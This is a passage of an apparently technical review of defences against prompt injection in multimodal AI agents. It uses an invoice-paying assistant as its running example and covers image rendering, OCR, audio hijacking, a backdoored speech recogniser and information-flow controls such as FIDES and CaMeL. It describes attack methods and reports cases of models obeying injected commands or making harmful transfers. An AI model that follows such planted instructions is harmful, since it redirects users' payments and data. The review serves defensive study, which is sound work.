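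They then tried to break the defence in three ways. One program used reinforcement learning to write short additions to an attack, and another used an AI agent to write and revise whole attacks. Both could optimise their attacks directly against the pictures. For the third, seven paid experts spent 144 hours attacking four of the models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one model in at least one format. The team then replayed every successful attack from all three sources against six models.

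The table shows attack success rates for those six. Each cell gives the rate with ordinary text first and the rate with Pictionary second.

| Model | DirectInject, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | AgentDojo banking, all adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
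| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0.0% | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100.0% → 97.8% |

Pictionary never raised the attack success rate, and it held up better than most of the text defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. It cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 83.3% to 31.0%, a real achievement under this much pressure. But it mostly helped models between the most and least vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite remained almost completely exposed, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 already resisted most typed attacks and each improved by only one task.

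The largest improvement, for Claude Haiku 4.5, also depends on an unusual instruction that told the model it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. Without that instruction, none of the reported attacks succeeded, and the model often held off on vague payment requests. A developer who lets the model ask questions might therefore gain less from the pictures than the table suggests.

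The worst case for GPT-5.4 mini may be higher than 31.0%, because the searches were smaller than the one by Chen and colleagues, who hijacked GPT-5.5 on nearly half of their documents using images alone. Their attacker also controlled the layout. When they moved the injected line away from its most effective position, the rate for GPT-5.5 fell to between 0% and 14%. Under Pictionary, the attacker chooses only the words, because the developer's software sets the position, typeface and size.

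Zhang and colleagues also compared Pictionary with three defences that use a model to remove injections or block suspicious documents. On GPT-5.4 mini, three attacks from the automated search succeeded 82.1% of the time with no defence, 32.1% with the best of those defences and 3.6% with Pictionary. Nobody had tuned the attacks to any of the defences, so this comparison is less informative than the results from adaptive attacks.

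### What the pictures cost

A model has to read the picture accurately to do its ordinary work. On DirectInject without attacks, every model answered all the questions correctly in both text and image formats. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, the success rates of the three models tested fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points with the image format.

Programming was harder. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software, and the team used 100 of its problems. Kimi-K2.6 solved 65% in both formats, but with pictures GPT-5.4 mini dropped from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. To edit a file, a model had to quote exactly the passage it was changing, and a single wrong character made the edit fail. With pictures, the share of Haiku's edits that failed for this reason rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Haiku could retry, so its overall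 score fell much less.

An invoice assistant has a similar problem with account numbers. The team asked the models to copy out pages from AgentDojo and checked the items that contained digits, an @ sign or a web address. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied all of these items correctly from text but only 92.7% from pictures. Many mistakes were in long runs of digits, where models added or dropped zeros. Checking against the supplier register would catch most misread account numbers, but not a misread amount.

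Misreading may also have made the security results look better than they should. If a model tries to pay the attacker but gets the account number wrong, AgentDojo counts the attack as a failure. When the team counted such attempts as successes, GPT-5.4 mini's attack success rate for fixed attacks with pictures rose from 7.7% to 12.3%. Developers can't rely on misreading as a defence, because the model may read the attacker's account number correctly and get a legitimate one wrong.

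In a separate test with long tool outputs, drawing all the text as one tall image cut Haiku's success on ordinary tasks from 90% to 14%, often because Anthropic's service rejected the image before the model received it. Splitting the text into pages raised the success rate to 99%. In the τ²-Bench and SWE-bench tests, which also used separate pages, using images raised the cost of running the models by about 26% to 55%.

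### Which commands survive

An average over many attacks can hide one that still works. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu and colleagues separated the attacks by what they asked for. They inserted three kinds of command into 191 documents that came with questions about their contents. Append commands asked for an extra line after the answer, format commands for the answer in a particular layout with a marker, and replace commands for a fixed phrase instead of the answer. Each of six models received every document both as text and as page images, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted.

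The table again gives the attack success rate for text first and for images second.

| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0.0% | 72.1% → 0.0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0.0% | 5.1% → 0.0% | 0.9% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
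| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0.0% |

Every model obeyed less often when the commands were in images, and five of the six almost never replaced their answers. Qwen3-VL-8B, however, still obeyed replace commands in images 77.96% of the time. This exception should worry the invoice firm most, because an attacker who wants to redirect a payment needs the assistant to report a different account number, not just add a line to its answer. Liu and colleagues used a conspicuous fixed phrase rather than a plausible false answer, so the test doesn't measure that attack directly.

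How the commands were presented also affected whether Qwen obeyed them. In the main test, the commands sat inside the document's own text, and Qwen obeyed append commands only 5% of the time. When the team gave each command its own page and tied its wording to the user's question, Qwen added the attacker's exact text in 51% to 59% of image cases, depending on the kind of text. Repeating a format command once on the page raised Qwen's obedience by another 24 percentage points.

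An attacker can also try more than one wording. Liu and colleagues prepared 16 candidate commands for each operation, ranked them on 30 documents, and tried the best ones on 60 others. They counted a document as compromised if any attempt produced exactly what the attacker wanted. With one attempt, Qwen's success rate for append commands was 37 percentage points lower in images than in text. After eight attempts, the difference was 3 points, and format commands had reached 100% in both. Eight attempts also largely closed the gap for Gemini in appending and formatting, but not in replacement. For GPT-5-nano, images remained clearly safer for all three operations.

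This result is a reason for caution about Pictionary, because eight attempts is a far smaller search than those Zhang and colleagues ran. The two studies used different models and goals, and making a model add a line is easier than making it pay an exact sum to an exact account. Still, a developer who measured the gap with one fixed attack could badly overestimate it.

The accuracy lost with images varied with the type of question. On the original questions, all six models kept at least 93% of their text scores. On new questions that required two separate pieces of evidence, Qwen kept only 62% and GPT-5-nano 89%, while Haiku, Gemini and GLM lost nothing. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) offers an explanation. It tested seven models and attributes most of the loss from converting text to images to the models' tendency not to reason through the problem, rather than to misreading the words. An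 invoice assistant may copy a total from an image without trouble but could struggle to match it against a discount on the next page.

### Reading a command without following it

A model can't obey a command it can't read, so Liu and colleagues tested whether failure to read the text explains the whole gap. They gave models the same pages with three different tasks: copying out the injected passage, identifying the requested action, and answering the ordinary question about the document.

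Gemini copied out 91% of the append commands and 98% of the format commands from images, and correctly identified more than 90% of both. But it carried out only 38% of the append commands and 58% of the format commands. GPT-5-nano identified more than half of these commands and carried out none. Qwen copied out about two-thirds of the append commands correctly, but obeyed none of those when it answered the ordinary question.

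When the team ran the copying test with typed text, Qwen obeyed the replace command instead of copying it in 89 of 90 cases. Its low copying score for text therefore has nothing to do with legibility. A developer couldn't rely on such a model to quote a suspicious passage for an employee to check.

A further test kept the page the same but varied whether the user's typed message prohibited or permitted the operation that the document requested. With permission, Gemini obeyed the append and format commands in images 100% of the time, and Qwen obeyed much more often than before. Both models could already read the commands but had lacked the user's authority to follow them.

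This suggests that the gap gives the least protection when the user asks the assistant to follow instructions in an image. If an employee only asks what an invoice says, a pictured command has to compete with that request. But if the employee asks the assistant to follow the payment instructions on the invoice, the request gives authority to whatever the invoice contains, including the small print. The result also fits the near-equal rates that Balakrishnan and colleagues found for a smaller Qwen model, since their typed note told the model to follow the image.

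Legibility still matters when text is very small. All four models that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested complied less often when the letters were 6 pixels high, and compliance rates levelled off at around 10 to 12 pixels. Shrinking the text would therefore have the same drawback as blurring it.

### How far training explains the gap

Zhang and colleagues tested their training explanation by comparing four open models before and after instruction tuning. For Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the success rate of attacks in text from 2.4% to 69.0%, but that of attacks in images only from 0% to 4.8%. The other three showed the same pattern to varying degrees, but the largest model, InternVL3.5-38B, already had a wide gap before tuning, with rates of 50.0% for text and 2.4% for images. Instruction tuning seems to widen the gap, but it can't be the only cause.

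The team also tried to shrink the gap by training three open models to follow 12,379 harmless instructions drawn as images. After this training, the success rate of attacks drawn as images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points on every model. The team didn't run the same training with typed instructions, so some of the rise could come from extra practice at following instructions in general.

If the explanation is even partly right, Pictionary could stop working without anyone attacking it. Developers now train models to operate computers from screenshots, which involves acting on words in images. A firm that relied on the gap between text and pixels would have to measure it again after every model update.

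Liu and colleagues looked for another difference inside Qwen3-VL-8B. They blocked attention, which lets a model draw on some tokens while processing others, so that no other token could draw on those at the command's position. For typed documents, this cut the success rate of append commands from 91% to zero. For images, the rate fell only from 53% to 47%. The team had to block the whole page to stop the attack, because the vision encoder spreads the command across the page's tokens before the language model receives them.

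This doesn't explain why Qwen obeys images less, but it means that a defence that tells the language model to ignore the suspicious part of an image probably acts too late. Covering the words in the image, as Samarakoon and colleagues did for the robot arm, removes the command before the encoder can spread it.

### What happens when image text enters the prompt

An OCR step moves words from an image, where the model tends to treat them as material, into text, where it tends to treat them as requests. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) had already warned about this.

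*Unvalidated Trust* describes a system in which OCR output enters the same pipeline as the user's typed words, with no extra check and no record that it came from an image. Its experiments used only text, so they couldn't show how much difference converting images to text makes.

Liu and colleagues measured that difference. They took documents with append and format commands, replaced the page images with OCR transcripts, and gave the transcripts to Qwen as text. On the 89 documents with usable results in every format, Qwen carried out the commands in these shares of cases:

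| What Qwen received | Commands carried out |
|---|---|
| Page images | 1.11% |
| OCR transcripts of those images | 41.80% |
| Original text | 70.96% |

Qwen was nearly 38 times as likely to obey a command in the OCR transcript as in the image it came from. Correcting the OCR mistakes inside the commands raised obedience by only about 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, so there is little evidence that these mistakes made the transcripts less dangerous than the original text. The corrections mainly helped Qwen reproduce the attacker's exact marker. Garbled OCR output therefore doesn't protect against commands that still work with a letter or two wrong.

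These figures come from one small model and exclude replace commands, which Qwen usually obeyed even in images. The 38-fold increase in obedience may not hold for other models or transcripts, but the figures do show that OCR can affect whether a model obeys the same words. A developer who adds OCR to make an invoice searchable or easier to filter could also make the model more likely to obey instructions in the small print.

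PDFs can cause the same problem without OCR. A service such as Anthropic's gives the model both an image of each page and the text extracted from it, so a visible command reaches the model in both forms. Sending only the page images avoids this, and is also the remedy for hidden text.

### Why marked transcripts still reduced attacks

Chen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they added a marked OCR transcript to the photograph, attacks succeeded less often on all three models they tested. The two results are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways.

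In Chen and colleagues' test, the main model still saw the photograph, so the transcript gave it a second copy of the injected line. In Liu and colleagues' test, the transcript replaced the only copy. The warnings around the transcript may also have protected the model, since a warning without any transcript produced much of the same reduction for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The warnings can't be the full explanation, though. Liu and colleagues also told Qwen that the document was untrusted and marked where it began and ended, yet it obeyed 41.80% of the commands in the transcripts. Perhaps a warning right beside the text works better than a general one, or the larger commercial models in the other test respond more to warnings.

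Labels alone may not be a reliable defence. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell examined how models internally represent who wrote a passage. When they put assistant-style text inside tags marking it as tool output, the models' internal activity still identified it as 85% to 98% assistant text, so style had far more influence than the tags. The study used typed text, but a transcript also reaches the model as text.

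The attacks also differed. Chen and colleagues had tuned their injected lines to the bare photograph, so adding almost anything to the input could have made them less effective. Liu and colleagues used fixed commands that favoured neither format in this way.

One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give several models the same set of documents as photographs alone, transcripts alone, or both, each with and without the same warning, which makes six conditions. They would test every condition twice, first with attacks tuned to the photograph alone without the warning, and then with attacks tuned to that condition.

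If the format matters most, the bare transcript should be more dangerous than the bare photograph, and adding it to the photograph should increase the danger. If the warning produced the benefit in Chen and colleagues' test, a photograph with a warning should do about as well as a photograph with a warning and a transcript. If the benefit came from disrupting a tuned attack, it should largely disappear once the attacker tunes the line to the transcript. The researchers would also need to include payments that the user had requested, since a defence that works by discouraging all tool calls would be useless to the invoice firm.

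Neither team ran this experiment. In the meantime, a developer who needs a transcript has good reason to keep it out of the user's message and to put a warning directly around it. Passing on only the fields the task requires would be safer still, because commands in the rest of the transcript would never enter the prompt.

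## Speech and video

A supplier can speak an instruction into a voice message about an invoice. Someone could also play a sound near an employee's phone while the employee dictates a request to the assistant. The voice message is only material for the assistant to process, but the phone's microphone also picks up the employee's real commands, so a defence there can't treat all sound as untrusted.

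Research on this problem began with *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. They showed that a doctored sound could make a model put the attacker's instruction into its own reply, which then influenced the rest of the conversation. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), by Chen, Wang and colleagues, describes this as a proof of concept on two models, with changes that a listener could hear. Their own attack, AudioHijack, is much harder to notice. Its average success rate on 13 models was 79% to 96%, depending on the attacker's goal, even though the attacker didn't know what the user would ask.

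### Transcripts and direct audio

In older voice systems, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and the language model receives only the transcript. The transcript usually omits tone, background noise and any sign that a second person was speaking, and the extra step adds delay.

Newer audio-language models take in sound directly. Some convert it into discrete tokens, which join the word tokens in the model's vocabulary. Others convert it into continuous vectors in the format the model uses for words, much as a VLM's projector does for images, and some do both. The model can then use tone and background sounds, but there is no transcript for a text filter to check. A developer could run a separate speech recogniser to produce a transcript, but the model might still respond to something the recogniser missed.

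### Screening the transcript

In a staged system, a developer can screen the transcript before it reaches the language model. *AudioGuard* (2026) includes such a filter, which correctly judged 93.6% of the recordings in one test set. Its accuracy was about three percentage points lower when the team trained it only on text without typical speech-recognition errors. However, the filter looks for harmful content, so it could miss a polite request to use a different bank account.

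Some speech recognisers are now built on language models, and *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists cases in which such a model carried out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. A filter on the transcript would then check the result of the instruction and might never receive its wording.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) tested a speech recogniser that an attacker had tampered with during training. The recogniser added a bank-transfer instruction to the transcript whenever a particular person spoke. Software passed the transcript to an agent as the user's message, and all four agents tested made harmful transfers. The attacker did not alter the audio, so checking the recording would not have revealed the attack. A firm that downloads a free recogniser for its invoice assistant therefore has to trust whoever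 trained the recogniser.

### Altering the sound

Developers can also process the sound to disrupt hidden changes. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists methods including compression, smoothing, lowering the sampling rate, and an audio version of diffusion purification. The survey also describes transcribing a recording whole and in pieces, since the transcripts of a doctored recording may not match.

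Compression is a doubtful defence. It can remove an attacker's small changes to audio, as it can with images, but *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that makes its changes in the features a compression program preserves. The paper concludes that compression is better understood as a way in for attackers than as a defence. This weakens the advice in *Unvalidated Trust* to convert all uploaded audio to one known format, though conversion may still stop cruder attacks.

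None of these methods is likely to remove an instruction spoken aloud unless it also makes the rest of the message unintelligible.

### Tests against hidden changes

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested five defences against AudioHijack. They report some results as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a doctored recording as more suspicious than a clean one. A detector with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than guessing at random.

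| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Warn the model and show it examples of injection | Cut the attack success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six goals |
| Ask the model whether its answer fits the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks and flagged 4% of clean recordings |
| Hide some of the audio tokens and measure how much the model's predictions change | AUC of 0.71 to 0.85 |
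| Distort the sound and measure the same change | AUC below 0.6 |
| Check how much attention the model pays to the recording compared with the user's request | Caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its flags were correct |

The team tested the first four defences only against attacks made for an undefended model. For the attention check, the best of the five, they also tried an attacker who knew about the check and made the recording draw less of the model's attention. The check then caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

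Like AVERT for images, the attention check requires access to the model's internals. The attacker needs similar access to create the recording, but can get it by using an open model related to the commercial one. The team sent recordings that had worked on open models to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, and between 41% and 65% of those meant to trigger tool misuse succeeded.

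### Separating two voices

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied sounds played while the user is speaking. They gave 11 audio models simulated tools and mixed spoken requests with ten types of injected command. They counted an attack as successful if a judging model found that the agent had followed the attacker's command instead of the user's request.

Attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average, and 69% against Gemini 3 Pro. The lowest rate was 27%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but that model carried out only 42% of ordinary requests correctly without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite's low rate may therefore reflect weak comprehension. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, among five models, those better at following instructions were generally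 easier to mislead.

Liu, Li and colleagues built a defence called CADV, which checks the sound before the agent receives it:

1. It separates the recording into a main voice and a second track, and continues only if the second track is loud enough.
2. It converts each track into a vector that represents the speaker's voice and measures how similar the two vectors are.
3. If the voices seem to differ, it transcribes the second track to see whether it contains meaningful speech rather than, for example, laughter.

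CADV blocks the request only if all three checks point to an injection. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the 11 models.

| Injected sound | Without CADV | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack (ultrasonic) | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Other high-frequency sound | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Pulsed sound | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
| Noise-like texture | 49.0% | 6.2% |
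| Sped-up speech | 42.3% | 20.4% |
| Average of all ten types | 49.4% | 13.9% |

These are large reductions, but it is puzzling that DolphinAttack still succeeded more often than any other attack when CADV was on, because the paper describes detection as especially good against it.

How often CADV wrongly blocks ordinary requests depends on where people use the assistant. Liu, Li and colleagues mixed such requests with background noise from six places, using 200 requests for each. CADV blocked at most 1.5% at a station, on a street, on a bus and in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting. They suggest asking the user to confirm in these cases, but acknowledge that this would still be a burden.

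The attackers did not adapt their attacks to CADV. The team expects it to be less reliable against an attacker who replays or clones the user's own voice, but leaves testing this to later work. CADV also relies on comparing two voices within one recording, so it would have nothing to compare if an attacker spoke while the user was silent. A supplier's voice message may also contain only one voice.

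Warnings in the prompt have been at best partly effective against audio injection. Liu, Li and colleagues tried two kinds on one of the models, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, and both reduced attacks by less than CADV did. Hou and colleagues found that such warnings had mixed effects.

### Recognising the speaker

A firm could use speaker verification to require each payment request to come from a known voice. An employee first records speech, and software stores a numerical model of the voice. The software then accepts later speech only if it is similar enough to the model. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) notes that newer systems built on language models can check the speaker's identity and the spoken words together.

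Liu, Li and colleagues decided against stored voices because audio agents often serve several people or strangers, and because attackers can imitate a voice. The first objection matters little to a small firm, which could register all its employees in an afternoon, but imitation is a more serious problem. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) describes countermeasures such as marking synthetic speech and checking that a live person is speaking, but these only make imitation less likely to succeed.

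A matching voice also doesn't prove that the speaker was talking to the assistant. An employee might tell a colleague on the phone to pay a supplier, and the assistant could pick up the remark. Software for detecting device-directed speech is meant to catch such cases. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* notes that current systems check the speaker's identity, the intended listener and the source of an instruction separately. It argues that this information has to stay attached to the words as they become text and then a tool call.

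Speaker verification would not have stopped the tampered recogniser, because the voice was genuine. It would be more useful for helping the assistant distinguish commands from content it is only meant to process. If the voice in a supplier's message doesn't belong to an employee, the assistant can summarise the message but should not follow instructions in it.

### Limiting what speech can trigger

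*Unvalidated Trust* proposes applying that rule to all transcribed speech. By default, the system would only describe what someone said, and acting on it would require a separate, verified step. For serious actions, the user would confirm through another channel, such as typing, because an attacker who can play a command through a loudspeaker can also play the word "yes". The system would tag each transcript with its source so that it could apply the rule, but the paper does not report a test of the rule.

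A strict version would make a voice assistant much less convenient, so some designs vary the rule with the circumstances. *From Intent to Action* (2026) is a benchmark for voice commands in cars. The system might allow a request to unlock the doors when the car is parked, refuse it at motorway speed, and hold it for confirmation if it doesn't recognise the speaker. The benchmark has a language model make this decision, though, and the command could mislead the model. A firm could put the simplest conditions in ordinary code, for example by letting a spoken request prepare a payment but not send it.

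One result from AudioHijack suggests that user confirmation helps. The attack tried to make three models read the user's calendar and email it to the attacker. It succeeded 95% and 83% of the time against two of them but only 59% against Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user before sending the email. No fixed rule required Voxtral-Mini to ask, so an attacker could sometimes get past this check.

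### Reading untrusted text aloud

Zhang and colleagues, who built Pictionary, also tested whether turning untrusted text into speech would make models less likely to follow instructions in it. They used a speech program to read the documents from their DirectInject benchmark aloud, then gave two audio models the recordings without transcripts. As before, an attack succeeded if the model called the attacker's chosen tool.

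| Model | Format | Attack success rate | Questions answered correctly, no attack | Questions answered correctly, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Audio-Mini | Text | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | Speech | 1.3% | 95% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Text | 50.5% | 100% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Speech | 15.8% | 100% | 93.4% |

Speech seems to have improved Qwen's answers under attack, but this may be an artefact of how rejected trials were counted. The service rejected one of the seven text attacks before it reached the model, which affected 56 of 392 trials. If the team counted these trials as failed attacks and wrong answers, text attacks would have succeeded in about 59% of the remaining trials, and Qwen would have answered about 96% of them correctly. Speech would then have protected Qwen more than the table suggests, but slightly reduced its accuracy.

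The team used only fixed attacks and calls the experiment a proof of concept. Generating speech also adds delay and expense, and limits document length. For a firm that receives invoices by email, turning them into speech has no obvious advantage over turning them into pictures.

The experiment also doesn't show that models are safe from spoken commands in general. The attacker wrote only the words and the developer's software produced the voice, so the attacker couldn't alter the sound as AudioHijack does. The user also typed the request, so speech was only content to process, not a source of instructions. In Liu, Li and colleagues' tests, the user spoke too, and the models often obeyed the injected voice. A model that has to take orders by voice probably can't treat speech as only content.

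### What video adds

A video model normally receives only a selection of a video's frames. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a two-minute video with 3,600 frames, from which a model takes 16, or about one every eight seconds. A message shown for one second at a random moment would have about a one-in-eight chance of appearing in a selected frame.

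Frame sampling blocks some brief messages by chance, but it also complicates screening. A detector that picks its own frames may check different ones from those the model receives. Some systems choose frames according to the user's question, so a video that passed one check could later supply frames that were not screened. A developer would have to screen the frames selected for each request.

Subtitles can stay on screen long enough to appear in several selected frames. *TempJail* (2026) studied how their wording and timing affect video models, but in jailbreaks rather than injections. A video file may also store subtitles as separate text. If the software passes that text to the model, the model could be more likely to follow an instruction there than the same words in the picture. The soundtrack can also carry instructions, and it has all the problems of recorded speech.

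A search in October 2026 found no published test of a defence against instructions injected into video. The closest study, *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 ways of cleaning selected frames on five video models. The attacks in that study aimed to stop a model from noticing violent, criminal or pornographic scenes, whereas an injection works only if the model takes in the attacker's message. In most of the combinations tested, the models still detected fewer than 10% of the harmful videos after cleaning, but this is weak evidence about whether the same cleaning would remove an instruction.

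They found that a method made specifically for video did no better than those made for images, because it relies on smooth motion between neighbouring frames, which is lost when frames are taken seconds apart. An injection detector that relied on motion would probably have the same problem unless it ran on the full video before the system selected any frames.

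## Labelling text by its source to decide which tools may run

Software gives each piece of text a provenance label that records its source, and a tool gate checks the label before any tool runs. A detector has to recognise an injected instruction, which can be hard when a supplier words it like ordinary business. The gate avoids this problem because it ignores the wording. It treats a request on an invoice to change a bank account the same as any other text on that invoice.

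Security engineers call the general method information-flow control. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976.

### How a label passes from a photograph to a payment

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a label with two parts. The integrity part is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), depending on whether an outsider could have written the data. The confidentiality part lists who may read it. When software combines several pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label. For integrity, with ⊔ meaning "combined with", the rule is

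$$T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U, \qquad U \sqcup U = U.$$

To protect confidentiality, only people allowed to read every input may read the result. If a clerk and a manager are allowed to read an invoice, and the manager and a lawyer are allowed to read the related contract, only the manager may read a summary of both.

The photographed invoice would pick up its integrity labels like this:

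1. The employee types a request, which the software labels T, and attaches the photograph, which it labels U because the supplier wrote the words on it.
2. OCR software transcribes the photograph, and the transcript inherits the U.
3. A model summarises the transcript. Software can't tell exactly which inputs shaped a model's answer, so it combines the labels of everything the model received, and the summary is U.
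4. The model proposes a payment. The account number and the amount inherit the U, and so does the decision to pay.
5. Before the payment runs, a tool gate compares these labels with the firm's policy and allows or blocks the call.

The labels do not depend on the quality of the OCR. Skewed text that a scanner misses, or a command made of pictures, still reaches the model inside an image labelled U.

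Step 1 is easy to get wrong because the photograph arrives in the employee's own message, so software that labels data by the sender's account would trust it. The label has to depend on who could have written the content. For a small firm, the safest default is to treat every image as untrusted.

### A policy for the invoice assistant

The firm could then write its rules as a table of sources and uses.

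| Use | Employee's typed request | Supplier register | Text from the invoice image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the amount | Allowed | Not applicable | Allowed, as a number only |
| Choose the payee and account | May name the supplier | Supplies the account number | Blocked |
| Start a payment | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Change the assistant's settings | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

An employee who types "pay the invoice from Hartley's" has started the payment and named the payee. The account number comes from the register and only the amount comes from the photograph, so a different account number in the small print would not be used. The supplier can still overcharge, because the amount comes from its own document. The firm would also need a spending limit or a check against the purchase order.

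With the five steps above, the gate would block every invoice, because the decision to pay is also labelled U. David C's rule of dropping to the author's privileges had the same problem. The software needs a way to keep the amount's label from spreading to everything else.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES for this. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. The main model can then request a payment to Hartley's for "the amount in variable 3" without reading the invoice. The decision and the payee remain T, and only the amount is U. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and extracts the amount.

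Sometimes the main model needs information about the untrusted text before it can choose the next step. In the FIDES design, a developer can restrict the second model's answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no. An attacker may still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction, so a policy can allow that answer where it would block free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a text-only benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacker goals. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent with no policy checks. Hiding untrusted text in variables cut this to 21, and adding the policy checks cut it to zero. (AgentDojo's own scoring still counted three, which the team inspected and rejected.) With the checks on, no injections really succeeded against the ordinary agent either, so the benefit of adding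 variables is then utility.

The table shows the share of tasks completed without any attack. The last column is a simple average of the other four.

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

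Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes about 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks, or 16% more with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. A firm with no checks would be more interested in the fall in task completion from 84.3% to 50.0%. Some of that loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Paying a bill according to its printed terms is a similar task.

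The zero also needs qualification, because the team marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This put the labels in the right places by design, whereas a firm has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. The attack also did not adapt to the defence, though rewording matters less here than with detectors. An adaptive attacker would have to find a source with the wrong label, or do damage through an action the policy allows.

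One such action is altering the content itself. An injected email could make the second model return an empty summary, which FIDES would send because its policy allows message bodies to come from untrusted text.

The rule for combining labels doesn't depend on the format of the data, so the security result should carry over to images better than a detector's would. The utility result may not carry over, because each field of an AgentDojo email can have its own label, while a photograph gets one label for everything in it.

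Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), developers label each source of data and declare which tools may run once untrusted data has entered the session. If a developer forgets to label a source, the software treats its data as trusted and public. A firm that added an OCR tool and forgot the label would lose its protection without warning. Microsoft has asked users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead, as they should for an assistant that reads suppliers' documents.

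### CaMeL's capability labels

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, uses more detailed labels called capabilities. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a CaMeL label as a pair consisting of the sources that have influenced a value and the components that may read it. If software subtracts a discount in a firm's records from a total on an invoice, the result's label lists both sources. A policy can then treat that figure differently from one that came from an unknown web page, whereas a two-value label would mark both as untrusted.

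CaMeL separates planning from reading. One model writes a short program from the user's request, and a second model extracts values from untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks a policy before each tool call. The policies are small Python functions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one that permits a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source. The invoice firm could write one that permits a payment only if the account number came from the supplier register.

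Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, so the results measure only utility. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and blocked 26. In the other 22, the policy allowed the plan, but the plan didn't do what the user wanted. On the 16 banking tasks, CaMeL completed 6 and blocked 8. A stronger model would probably write better plans, but it wouldn't remove blocks that the policy requires.

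Source labels describe values, so they don't show when a plan skips a step. A firm that wants a purchase order checked before every payment would have to write that rule separately. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts, such as one that disconnects a computer without asking for approval. A simplified version of CaMeL caught only the plan that passed an untrusted value to a tool. The team chose the plans to show CaMeL's limits, so the result doesn't measure how often CaMeL would catch unsafe plans in general.

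### Meta's Rule of Two

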